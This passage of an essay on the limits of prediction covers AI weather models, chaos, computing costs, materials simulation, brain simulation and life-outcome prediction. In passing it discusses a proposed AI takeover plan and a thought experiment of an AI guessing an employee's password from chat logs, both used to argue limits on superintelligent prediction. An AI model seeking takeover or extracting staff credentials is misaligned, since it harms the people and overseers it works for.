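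ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in February 2025 and added an AI ensemble in July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report errors typically 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based system. The improvement gives half a day to a day of extra warning for rain, but Haiden and colleagues estimate a gain of only about a third of a day for large-scale pressure patterns. The AI model predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based system does, but it predicts their strength less well. It also uses a coarser grid, with cells 31 km wide. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced both AI systems with second versions, which added forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

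AI models run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. Figures in a presentation by ECMWF (2026) imply that an AI forecast takes about 600,000 times less computing, not counting the one-off computing needed to reconstruct the past weather. The forecast horizon has grown by less than a day alongside these savings, so a shortage of computing power can't be the main limit on weather forecasts.

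The starting state still matters most, and most AI models get theirs from a physics-based system. ECMWF found that its first AI ensemble performed worse when started from the upgraded physics-based system's data, so it had to replace the ensemble and the physics-based system at the same time. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental model that forecasts directly from observations. If this approach eventually extracts more information from the same observations, it could extend forecasts by some of the days that remain between the practical and intrinsic limits.

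AI models can forecast the weather well after training on forty years of data, although they still struggle with extremes more severe than any in that data. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and one calculation put the necessary record at 10³⁰ years. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain that such estimates assumed a forecaster would search the record for a day almost identical to today. People mistook the limit on this method for a limit on all forecasting from data. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another.

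### The missing butterfly effect

If AI models have learned how the atmosphere behaves, they might also show how predictable it is. Selz and Craig (2023) made tiny changes to the starting state of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. The resulting forecasts diverged slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect. This could mean either that the model missed the fast growth of small errors in the real atmosphere or that physics-based models had exaggerated it.

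In their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models and a physics-based model on a 2.5 km grid. They ran each model five times from one date in June 2021, with starting differences a thousandth as large as today's uncertainty. In the physics-based model, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. Some AI models showed no fast growth. Others did, but the differences were not closely connected with rain, and two of the models lost their fast growth on a different type of processor. Selz and Craig conclude that the fast growth in the AI models came from numerical noise. From about the second day onwards, the differences doubled roughly once a day in all the models. Failing to reproduce the fast early growth therefore does little harm to everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are large enough to grow at this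 slower rate from the beginning.

Chen and colleagues examined four newer AI models designed to produce ensembles. These models also failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of small differences, although the differences spread to larger scales over time.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the complete data reproduced something like the butterfly effect. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at longer intervals, did not, but they forecast those variables about seven times more accurately. Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps has no butterfly effect and gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps shows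 butterfly-like error growth and gives useful forecasts for only 2 days. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds some error.

They argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small eddies without simulating them, so small errors cannot grow. The network is a good coarse-grained model but a poor test of the predictability limit, because two runs can agree with each other for weeks and still both be wrong about the real weather.

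### A 27-day forecast made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, compared an AI model with the real weather instead of with itself. They used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, and asked whether any starting state would have produced a much longer accurate forecast. For each date they followed the same procedure:

1. They ran GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere.
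2. They compared the result with the weather that followed.
3. They worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error.
4. They made those changes and repeated the process, gradually extending the comparison from 2 days to 14, or in some cases 32.

Across 732 start times in 2020, this cut the error of ten-day forecasts by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every forecast. In the 61 cases extended to 32 days, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

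No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the second step uses weather that had not yet happened. Using later weather also makes the result hard to interpret, because some of the changes may have corrected errors in the recorded starting state, while others may have cancelled out errors that GraphCast would make later. Changes of the second kind provide little information about the atmosphere, and chaos makes them easy to find, since a tiny adjustment at the start can change a forecast greatly by the third week.

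Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. The adjustments cut its four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but the gains differed in the larger sample. The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of the adjustments, because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the information in them. Even so, much of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast.

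Forecasters would get very little of this gain without hindsight. When Vonich and Hakim applied the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2%. The rest of each adjustment was specific to its date, and adjustments made a few days apart had little in common.

The authors still think that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for a month, and that rapid growth at small scales may affect them only weakly. They note that the adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in a starting state and formed physically sensible patterns. On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests the recorded data underestimate. These findings make the two-week limit less certain for the largest weather patterns. Running the adjusted states in a physics-based model, which the authors suggest as future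 work, would be a stronger test. The practical limit will not change until someone can find such starting states from past observations alone.

### Seasons and climate

Forecasters can predict some averages further ahead than they can predict the weather on individual days. Beyond two weeks, their skill comes mostly from parts of the Earth that change slowly, especially the oceans. During an El Niño, for example, the surface of the tropical Pacific stays unusually warm for months and shifts the odds of rain and heat across much of the world. Seasonal forecasters can tell that a wet winter is more likely than usual, but they cannot predict which days will be wet.

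This skill is modest and intermittent. ECMWF's forecasts of average conditions in the second week ahead have been improving, but those for the third and fourth weeks have improved only marginally. Seasonal skill was low in 2025, when there was no strong El Niño or La Niña, its cool counterpart. Haiden and Chevallier report that the seasonal forecasts captured the broad pattern of summer temperatures but missed an unusually cold winter in North America. The forecasts also predicted the earlier change from El Niño to La Niña and back to neutral conditions, but overestimated its size.

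Climate projections extend decades ahead and depend even less on the starting state of the air. Two simulations that begin with slightly different winds will produce different weather on any given day in 2060 but similar averages if they use the same sunlight, greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Projections predict future climate better than the historical average does because greenhouse gases are changing the climate.

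Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models can closely reproduce the climate statistics of the physics-based simulations they learn from. Predicting a changed climate is harder. In simplified tests, models trained on incomplete data failed to reproduce how a system responds to a change in outside influences. A record of the past 40 years contains no example of a much warmer world, so a model trained only on that record has to extrapolate. Physics-based models can calculate the effect of extra greenhouse gases from known laws, but they still need an estimate of how much fossil fuel people will burn.

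## What feasible computing power can and cannot simulate

Faster computers have helped extend weather forecasts by about a day per decade, but chaos will probably prevent even much larger computers from forecasting daily weather far beyond two weeks. For many other systems, the calculation itself is the obstacle, even if a forecaster knows the starting state and the exact equations. The atmosphere and the electrons in a solid are good tests of what 10²⁷ to 10³² operations could simulate, because physicists know the equations for both.

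### A cost ladder for the atmosphere

In *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences*, Hoefler, Calotoiu and colleagues (2024) counted the operations needed by ICON, a leading European weather and climate model. On a grid with cells 1.23 km wide, simulating thirty years takes 1.1 × 10²² arithmetic operations, or 3.7 × 10²³ operations if the count includes others such as fetching data. A ten-day forecast covers about 1/1,100 of that time, so it takes about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations of all kinds. As a round number, 10²⁰ operations is a reasonable starting point.

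A simple count supports this estimate. The grid has 336 million columns of 70 layers, or 2.3 × 10¹⁰ cells, and ten days contain 86,400 steps of 10 seconds. The model therefore performs 2 × 10¹⁵ cell updates. The estimate implies about 5,000 arithmetic operations per update, which is plausible for code that calculates wind, water and radiation.

Supercomputers already run such simulations much faster than real time. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, ran ICON with oceans, vegetation and the carbon cycle on 20,480 chips at 145.7 simulated days per day, so ten days take about an hour and 40 minutes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SD3*, reached 205.7 days per day on a slightly coarser 1.5 km grid. At peak speed, the chips in the ICON run could have performed about 4 × 10²¹ operations during a ten-day forecast, several hundred times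 the arithmetic it needs, but they spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. The figure of 10²⁰ could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

Halving the width of the grid cells in all three dimensions requires 16 times as much computation. There are eight times as many cells, and the time step also has to halve, because the calculation becomes unstable if a sound wave can travel more than one cell in a single step. In general, the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the refinement. Hoefler and colleagues put the increase at 8 to 16 times per doubling of resolution, where the lower figure assumes that the vertical layers stay the same.

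| Cell width | Operations for ten days | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10²⁰ | An hour or two on the largest supercomputers |
| 100 m | 10²⁴ | |
| 18 m | 10²⁷ | One of the largest AI training runs of 2026 |
| 3 m | 10³⁰ | |
| 1 m | 10³² | A year of the world's electricity with today's chips |
| 1 mm | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴² | Fine enough for the smallest eddies |
| Every molecule | 10⁵⁹ | |

Most of this table is insensitive to the starting figure because, under the fourth-power rule, a hundredfold error in the number of operations changes the feasible cell width only about threefold. For the 1 mm row, the rule would give 10⁴⁴ operations, but a direct count gives roughly 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴². The lowest 10 km of the atmosphere, where most weather happens, contains 5 × 10²⁷ cubic millimetres of air. With time steps between a few millionths and a ten-thousandth of a second, ten days take between 10¹⁰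 and 3 × 10¹¹ steps, and each cell needs 100 to 1,000 operations per step. The direct count is lower because it leaves out the thin upper air and assumes simpler equations, which need no approximate formulas for turbulence at this cell width.

The last row is based on the atmosphere's mass of 5 × 10¹⁸ kg, or about 10⁴⁴ molecules. If each molecule collides once every billionth of a second and each collision takes only one operation to compute, simulating ten days takes about 10⁵⁹ operations.

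Memory would run out before operations did. The ICON run tracked almost 10¹² values, which occupy 8 terabytes, and halving the grid spacing multiplies both by eight. Half a million AI chips with 200 gigabytes of fast memory each could hold a grid with a spacing of about 55 m. A 4 m grid would need nearly three thousand times as much memory.

Adding chips also brings diminishing returns, because a simulation must calculate its time steps one after another and neighbouring chips must exchange data at every step. When Liang and colleagues used eight times as many chips on the same grid, their model ran only about three times faster. On a 1 mm grid with time steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, the computer would have to calculate each step in less than a ten-thousandth of a second to stay ahead of the weather.

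### The least energy a computation can use

Chips will become more efficient, but a principle that Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed in 1961 sets a firmer limit than today's efficiency. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule Nanomagnetic Switch Supports Fundamental Limit of Computing* describes a 2012 experiment in which the physicist Eric Lutz and colleagues used a laser trap to show that a real device can reach this minimum.

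The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That is 1.14 × 10²⁰ joules, which could erase at most 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits at room temperature. Cooling the computer would lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that ordinary processors discard up to one bit at every logic gate, and a circuit that multiplies two numbers has about a thousand gates. At a thousand erasures per operation, the year's electricity would power 4 × 10³⁷ operations, enough for a grid of about 4 cm, although the total of 4 × 10⁴⁰ erasures might at first seem just enough for a 1 mm grid.

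Real chips are far from this limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy of one low-precision arithmetic operation at about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 50 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about thirty times as much energy as the operation. Engineering will therefore limit computing power far more than thermodynamics will in the coming decades.

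Landauer's bound applies only to computers that erase information. In a reversible computer, each step preserves enough information to reconstruct the previous one, so in principle the machine could use far less energy. But reversible designs need extra time or memory, and they wouldn't make a molecularly accurate simulation of the atmosphere possible. Even if one atom could store everything about one molecule, the memory would need as many atoms as the atmosphere has molecules.

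### When leaving out the detail works

Coarse-grained models work well when the fine detail averages out. If N parts vary independently, each by a typical amount σ, their average varies by σ/√N. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so random differences between them change its pressure by less than a billionth.

Averaging is much less effective when the parts vary together. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the average varies by

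σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The standard deviation of the average never falls below σ√ρ, however large N becomes. For a million independent parts, it is 0.1% of σ. If each pair of parts has a correlation of 0.01, it is about 10% of σ, and adding another million parts barely reduces it.

Coarse-grained models can also fail when a process has a threshold. Suppose half of a grid cell has a relative humidity of 85% and the other half has 105%. Cloud forms in the moist half, but a model that stores only the average, 95%, would produce no cloud. Modellers use approximate formulas to correct for this, but the formulas include numbers that nobody can derive from the average. According to a cloud researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine (2026), "You have to guess a little bit" when choosing these numbers.

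These guesses affect forecasts of global warming. Low clouds reflect sunlight, and the motions that form them are only tens of metres across. Models differ in how these clouds respond to warming, according to CliMA (2017), a climate modelling group based at Caltech. In the most sensitive models, warming reaches 2°C above pre-industrial levels when carbon dioxide reaches 470 parts per million, compared with almost 600 in the least sensitive. If emissions keep rising fast, carbon dioxide will take about a generation to rise from the lower level to the higher one.

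CliMA estimated that no global model would resolve low clouds before the 2060s. Climate models of the time had cells 50 to 100 km wide, but *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) reports a run of 124 years on a 2.6 km grid. Liang and colleagues say that shallow clouds need a grid of 10 to 100 m. By the fourth-power rule, simulating thirty years would take about 10²⁷ operations at 100 m and 10³¹ at 10 m. The 100 m run would need about as many operations as a large AI training run, but it would occupy the chips for longer because weather code uses them inefficiently. Here, more computing power could greatly improve an important forecast.

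Without waiting for a global run, researchers can simulate a small patch of cloud in fine detail and use the results to improve the formulas in a coarse model. Caltech's *Low-Level Cloud Loss Amplifies Global Warming* reports that a team that included Google researchers simulated low clouds over the Pacific this way and found that the clouds' response to warming amplifies the warming. This method works if the sampled patches represent clouds elsewhere, and clouds in a warmer climate that nobody has observed.

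### Calculating the properties of matter

One way to predict how matter behaves without experiments is to calculate it from the laws of physics. For ordinary materials, the central law is the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known for a century. In 2023 titotal, the pseudonymous computational physicist who wrote the essay about the falling apple, argued that solving it takes so much computation that even a superintelligence would have to settle for approximations.

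titotal's example is the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. Small errors matter because raising the band gap of a green LED by 10% would shift its light most of the way to blue.

The exact calculation requires the *wavefunction*, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. Each electron has three coordinates, so an arrangement has 84. With a coarse grid of ten points per coordinate, the wavefunction contains 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of these numbers repeat because electrons are interchangeable, but more than 10⁶⁰ distinct ones remain, too many for any computer to store one by one. Each additional electron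 multiplies the full count by a thousand.

Physicists avoid this table with *density functional theory* (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. In principle the density determines the lowest energy exactly, but nobody knows the exact formula for the part of that energy that comes from the way electrons avoid one another, so physicists approximate it. The simplest approximation treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas, and it often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more.

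A more expensive method, known as GW, calculates how the surrounding electrons weaken the force between any two of them. It predicts band gaps much more accurately. The cost of simple DFT grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and that of GW grows with the fourth power. To compare them, titotal assumed a 128-core computer that needs one minute for a DFT calculation with 100 electrons, and ignored other differences between the methods:

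| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16.7 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These times are for a small, 128-core computer, which performs perhaps 5 × 10¹² operations a second. In 19,000 years it would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the number in a large AI training run. With 10³² operations, GW could handle about 760,000 electrons, the number that form the bonds in a cube of silicon 16 nanometres wide. Feasible computing power is therefore enough for many calculations that titotal's table appears to rule out, but far too little to simulate any object large enough to see.

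The stronger part of titotal's argument concerns accuracy. Even the full version of GW was wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond. Running it for longer wouldn't guarantee an answer within 1%, because the approximation itself introduces error. However, these results come from a 2006 study and show the limits of only one method. Mathematics may limit how accurate anyone can be in a given time, as titotal says, but nobody knows where that limit lies for band gaps. A superintelligence might find a much better approximation, but it's also possible that none exists.

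Even a perfect method would need an accurate description of the system it was simulating. A real block of silicon contains impurities and defects, and titotal points out that no one can calculate its exact band gap without measuring them.

Even inaccurate calculations can save a great deal of laboratory work. Researchers looking for a new material may start with thousands of candidates, discard 90% after a rough calculation, test the rest with a more careful one, and make only the last few, choosing among them by experiment. An error of 10% is acceptable in the early rounds.

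### Learned shortcuts

A *learned shortcut* is a model that learns from data or simulations to give an answer without running the full calculation. AI weather models are one example. The most famous is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century, and it compares each new protein with its evolutionary relatives.

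AlphaFold shows that a problem can be solved even when simulating the underlying physics would take too much computing power. This shortcut depends on evolution having favoured proteins that fold reliably, which makes the ones people care about easier to predict than an arbitrary chain of the same length. Biologists still need experiments to find out how a protein moves, what a mutation does to it and whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient.

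Chemists use a different shortcut to simulate how atoms move. They calculate the forces on atoms in many small samples with DFT, then train a neural network to predict those forces from the positions of nearby atoms. The network, called a *machine-learned potential*, is much faster than DFT and can simulate far more atoms. But Miret, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough* that researchers rely too heavily on DFT for training data, and that these potentials cannot yet run large simulations reliably across diverse materials.

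A network trained on DFT calculations also learns their errors. Germanium is a semiconductor, so it has a band gap, but *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* notes that a leading database of DFT calculations shows it without one. AlphaFold avoided this problem because its training data came from measurements. Materials science has no comparable collection of measured data, so someone would have to do the experiments before a network could be trained the same way.

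Good average accuracy may not be enough to find new materials either. A compound is stable only if its energy is lower than that of every combination of substances it could break down into. Many candidates are close to this threshold, so even a small error in a compound's predicted energy can make it look stable when it isn't. *Beyond the Benchmark*, a talk to the American Physical Society, discusses this mismatch between measuring errors in energy and deciding which materials are worth making.

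Other researchers use machine learning to improve DFT itself. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Skala, a neural network that replaces the approximate part of the energy formula. They trained it on compute-intensive calculations that approximate the wavefunction much more closely. Its typical error in the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, roughly the accuracy chemists need to predict reactions. Skala doesn't solve the band-gap problem, because it was trained on small molecules, not solids. Titotal's *AI is not taking over material science (for now)* reports that an earlier functional from DeepMind proved too unreliable for wide use, but credits machine-learned potentials with a large improvement in simulations of moving atoms.

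Quantum computers offer a way to represent wavefunctions too large for ordinary computers to store. The state of n *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits, has 2ⁿ components, so 280 perfect qubits could represent all 10⁸⁴ numbers for the salt example. But reading out the qubits reveals only a tiny part of that information, and preparing the right state can be hard. In October 2025, Google announced that its Willow chip had run one physics calculation 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could. The company also tested the technique on molecules with 15 and 28 atoms, but this was a proof of principle that depended on laboratory measurements of the same molecules. Even a perfect quantum computer would help only with problems that have a suitable quantum algorithm, and it could not supply missing data about a particular sample.

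These results weaken titotal's argument but don't overturn it. AlphaFold showed that a good answer can take far less computing power than an exact simulation. But each shortcut works within the range of its training data, which have to come from experiments or slower calculations. A forecaster who wants to predict something truly new will therefore often have to test it. In the same 2023 essay, titotal applies this conclusion to a proposed plan for an AI takeover.

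### Systems that offer no shortcut

For some systems, there may be no general way to find out what they will do except to follow their rules step by step. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, calls this property *computational irreducibility*. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which the colour of each cell depends on its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of these rules soon produce a repeating pattern, which anyone can extend to the millionth row. Others produce patterns so intricate that calculating every earlier row seems to be the quickest way to find the millionth.

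A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) is chaotic but has an exact shortcut. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so a computer can calculate the thousandth step without calculating the earlier ones. The obstacle is precision, because the result depends on about the first thousand binary digits of the starting value. Forecasting an irreducible system requires computing every step, even if the starting state is simple and known exactly.

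Having to simulate every step of a system limits a forecaster only if the simulation can't run faster than the system itself. A computer can run a row of cells billions of steps ahead of someone who colours them by hand, even if the rule has no shortcut. Irreducibility becomes a serious limit when the system is so large that simulating it takes longer than waiting for the outcome, as with the molecules of the atmosphere.

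Wolfram also argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that a forecaster can predict without following every detail. Examples include the pressure of a gas and the slow change in a planet's orbit, which Laskar calculated without tracking the planet's position. Wolfram thinks science progresses by finding more of these pockets. He suggests that a bigger brain could hold more of them in mind and so build a more precise model of the world. He notes that human languages have about 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can contain millions of patterns that behave somewhat like concepts.

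The argument supports both sides of the debate about superintelligence, because it gives reason to expect both that some things will remain unpredictable and that a larger mind would find regularities people have missed. It doesn't show how much of the world falls into either category. Infinitely many pockets of reducibility could exist without any of them containing the answer someone wants. Wolfram's view is also a broad principle drawn largely from simple programs, so it can't show that a particular market or war is irreducible, and researchers have to look for shortcuts case by case.

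### Whether hard problems prevent a decisive advantage

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and the work for every known exact method can grow explosively as the list gets longer. The writer Ramez Naam uses such growth to argue against a sudden leap in AI. If most important problems are like this, a machine with a thousand times more computing power can solve only slightly larger ones, and so gains only a slight advantage.

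Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of this argument. Complexity theory describes the difficulty of finding exact solutions in the worst case, whereas people usually need good solutions to ordinary cases. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. The theory also ignores constant factors, so two programs in the same complexity class can differ in speed by a factor of a thousand. An agent can often change the problem, too; for example, a warehouse robot with poor vision does well if there are barcodes on the floor. Naam's own examples included protein folding, which AlphaFold later made far more tractable.

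These points defeat the general claim that computational complexity makes superintelligence harmless, but they are less persuasive about forecasting. A route that is 0.05% too long is almost as good as the shortest one, and anyone can check its length by adding up the distances. By contrast, an approximate forecast of a chaotic system has no value beyond the prediction horizon, and nobody can check it until the event. A better algorithm does not supply the missing digits of the starting state.

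Gwern's other argument is that small advantages add up. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3,358, against a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. Under the standard rating formula, this gap gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If it wins each game with that probability, it wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time. This calculation ignores draws, which are common at this level. Much smaller advantages also add up over enough games. A player who wins 55% of games would win a majority of 101 games about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 games more than 99.9% of the time.

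That reasoning requires many fairly independent contests, an advantage that persists after opponents adapt, and losses that the player can survive. Investors who make thousands of small trades may meet these conditions. But an error rate low enough to make a player almost unbeatable over a match can still make a long plan likely to fail if every step must succeed. If each step works 94% of the time, a 20-step plan succeeds only 29% of the time, unless the planner can notice a failed step and try again.

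## Predicting one person

Some plans that people attribute to a superintelligence require it to know what a particular person will say or do. Simulating that person's brain might seem the surest way to find out, and a brain is much smaller than the atmosphere.

### Simulating a brain

The computing power needed depends on how much detail matters. The simplest estimates multiply the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often neurons fire. If 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on one signal per second, a model needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The table below expands the AI Impacts estimates given earlier to include the levels of detail between whole neurons and molecules, and shows how long each simulation could run on 10²⁹ operations.

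| What the model follows | Operations per second | Running time on 10²⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses and firing rates | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ | 30,000 years to 3 billion years |
| Some of the complexity inside each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 300 to 300,000 years |
| Proteins and the fine branches of neurons | 10²¹ | 3 years |
| The random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ | A hundred-trillionth of a second |

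Scaling up from the computing needed to do the retina's job gives an estimate of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain. An estimate based on the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle gives 10²² to 10²³. In an informal poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, most experts put the figure between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

The estimates differ so much because nobody has found a scale at which the finer detail in a brain averages out, as the motion of air molecules does in a tyre. If a neuron's behaviour depends on what a few of its proteins do, a model has to track those proteins. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known how they connect since 1986, but AI Impacts noted in 2023 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm, partly because of a lack of funding.

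A wiring diagram also leaves out the strength of each connection. To predict a particular person, a simulator would need the present strengths of about 10¹⁴ synapses, and no instrument can measure them in a living brain. On most of the estimates, measurement is therefore a bigger obstacle than computing power.

### What chaos in the brain rules out

Heninger and Johnson argue that even if someone managed to copy a brain, the copy would soon stop matching the original. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs can all behave chaotically. AI Impacts says the Lyapunov time for this chaos is typically less than a second, and concludes that even the most accurate copy physics allows could not predict the original's exact activity for more than a second.

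That conclusion is too strict, because the Lyapunov time measures how fast errors grow, not how long a forecast lasts. With a Lyapunov time of half a second, a copy accurate to one part in a million would stay useful for about 7 seconds, and a copy accurate to one part in a trillion for about 14. Neither copy would be useful for predicting what a person will do tomorrow.

Useful predictions about a person concern habits and choices, and these don't require predicting exact neural activity. A commuter's neurons never fire in quite the same pattern twice, but she reaches the same office every morning because she steers back when she notices she is drifting out of her lane. AI Impacts suggests that such predictions can work because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have steady statistics, and because people can use their own similar brains to guess what others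 will do.

AI Impacts also suggests that such guesses might beat a neuron-by-neuron simulation, just as historical averages beat a weather forecast made too far ahead. This comparison holds for a single run, but many runs from slightly different starting states would show the range of things the person might do, as an ensemble of forecasts does for the weather. Chaos doesn't determine the width of that range, which may be very narrow for a commuter at eight in the morning.

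### Information that the predictor never had

Predicting one person requires facts about that person, even with a perfect model of how people think. In 2023, titotal illustrated this with an employee of an AI company who has set a password of up to ten characters and chats with a new model for a week. titotal asked whether the AI could guess the password on the first attempt, using only the chat log and a month of computing.

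There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to combine ten lower-case letters and digits, so singling one out takes about 52 bits of information. The AI has some of this information from the start, because people prefer memorable passwords and leaked databases show which ones are common. The chat might also reveal the employee's native language, age and education, all of which make some passwords more likely. After that, the log helps less and less. For example, it doesn't show whether an irritable reply came from an irritable person or from someone whose boss had just shouted at them. If perfect reasoning still leaves a million equally likely passwords, the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the right one, and making the computer a billion times faster wouldn't improve that chance.

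In titotal's second version, the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. There are far fewer cat names than passwords, but the chat log contains almost no evidence about which name is right. The employee's parents adopted the cat from someone else, so the name reflects the taste of a stranger who met them once, twenty years ago.

An old photograph with a caption would settle the question, and so might a casual remark about pets if it led the employee to mention the cat. The AI may be able to get the information it lacks by searching or asking, but not by thinking longer. Passwords are also unusually hard to predict, since people choose them to be hard to guess. Whether someone will do well at school or lose a job has far fewer possible answers, and the person's past contains at least some information about it.

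### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, tested the children, and visited their homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an open contest that used these data. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest: the child's grades, the child's grit, whether the family was evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the child's main carer lost a job, and whether that carer took part in job training.

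Many of the 160 teams that entered used machine learning. The organisers measured skill against a baseline that predicts the average outcome for everyone. The best skill was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because this measure uses squared errors, a skill of 0.2 means the typical error was only 11% smaller than the baseline's.

The organisers also built a simple model with just four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus the same outcome, or a close substitute, at age nine. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so combining them hardly helped. The teams tended to fail on the same families, usually those whose outcomes were far from the average. This suggests that the data contained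 little more that could improve the predictions, although all the teams could have missed the same useful information.

The scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes are much rarer than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction and 23% of carers had taken part in job training. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family already gives a Brier score of 0.056, and a skill of 0.05 lowers it only to 0.054. The contest's data were also limited, because families reported the outcomes themselves and the organisers withheld genetic and geographic data to protect privacy.

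Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

### Where the error came from

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides the error into the same two parts as the Brier score formula given earlier. These are irreducible error and *learning error*, which is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome for people with identical records.

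To find out what caused the errors, the team interviewed 40 families from the study. Most had a child whose grades were much higher or lower than the contest's best algorithm had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

In some families, something important had happened after the child turned nine. A girl the team calls Bella had a happy childhood and stable parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella started to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but in the term used to measure his grades he studied in the basement, where he often played video games. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the predicted average was 3.15. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

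Other causes existed before age nine, but the survey missed them or recorded them in too little detail. Lola's grades averaged 3.75, above the predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey's grades averaged 1.25, below the predicted 2.71. She had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

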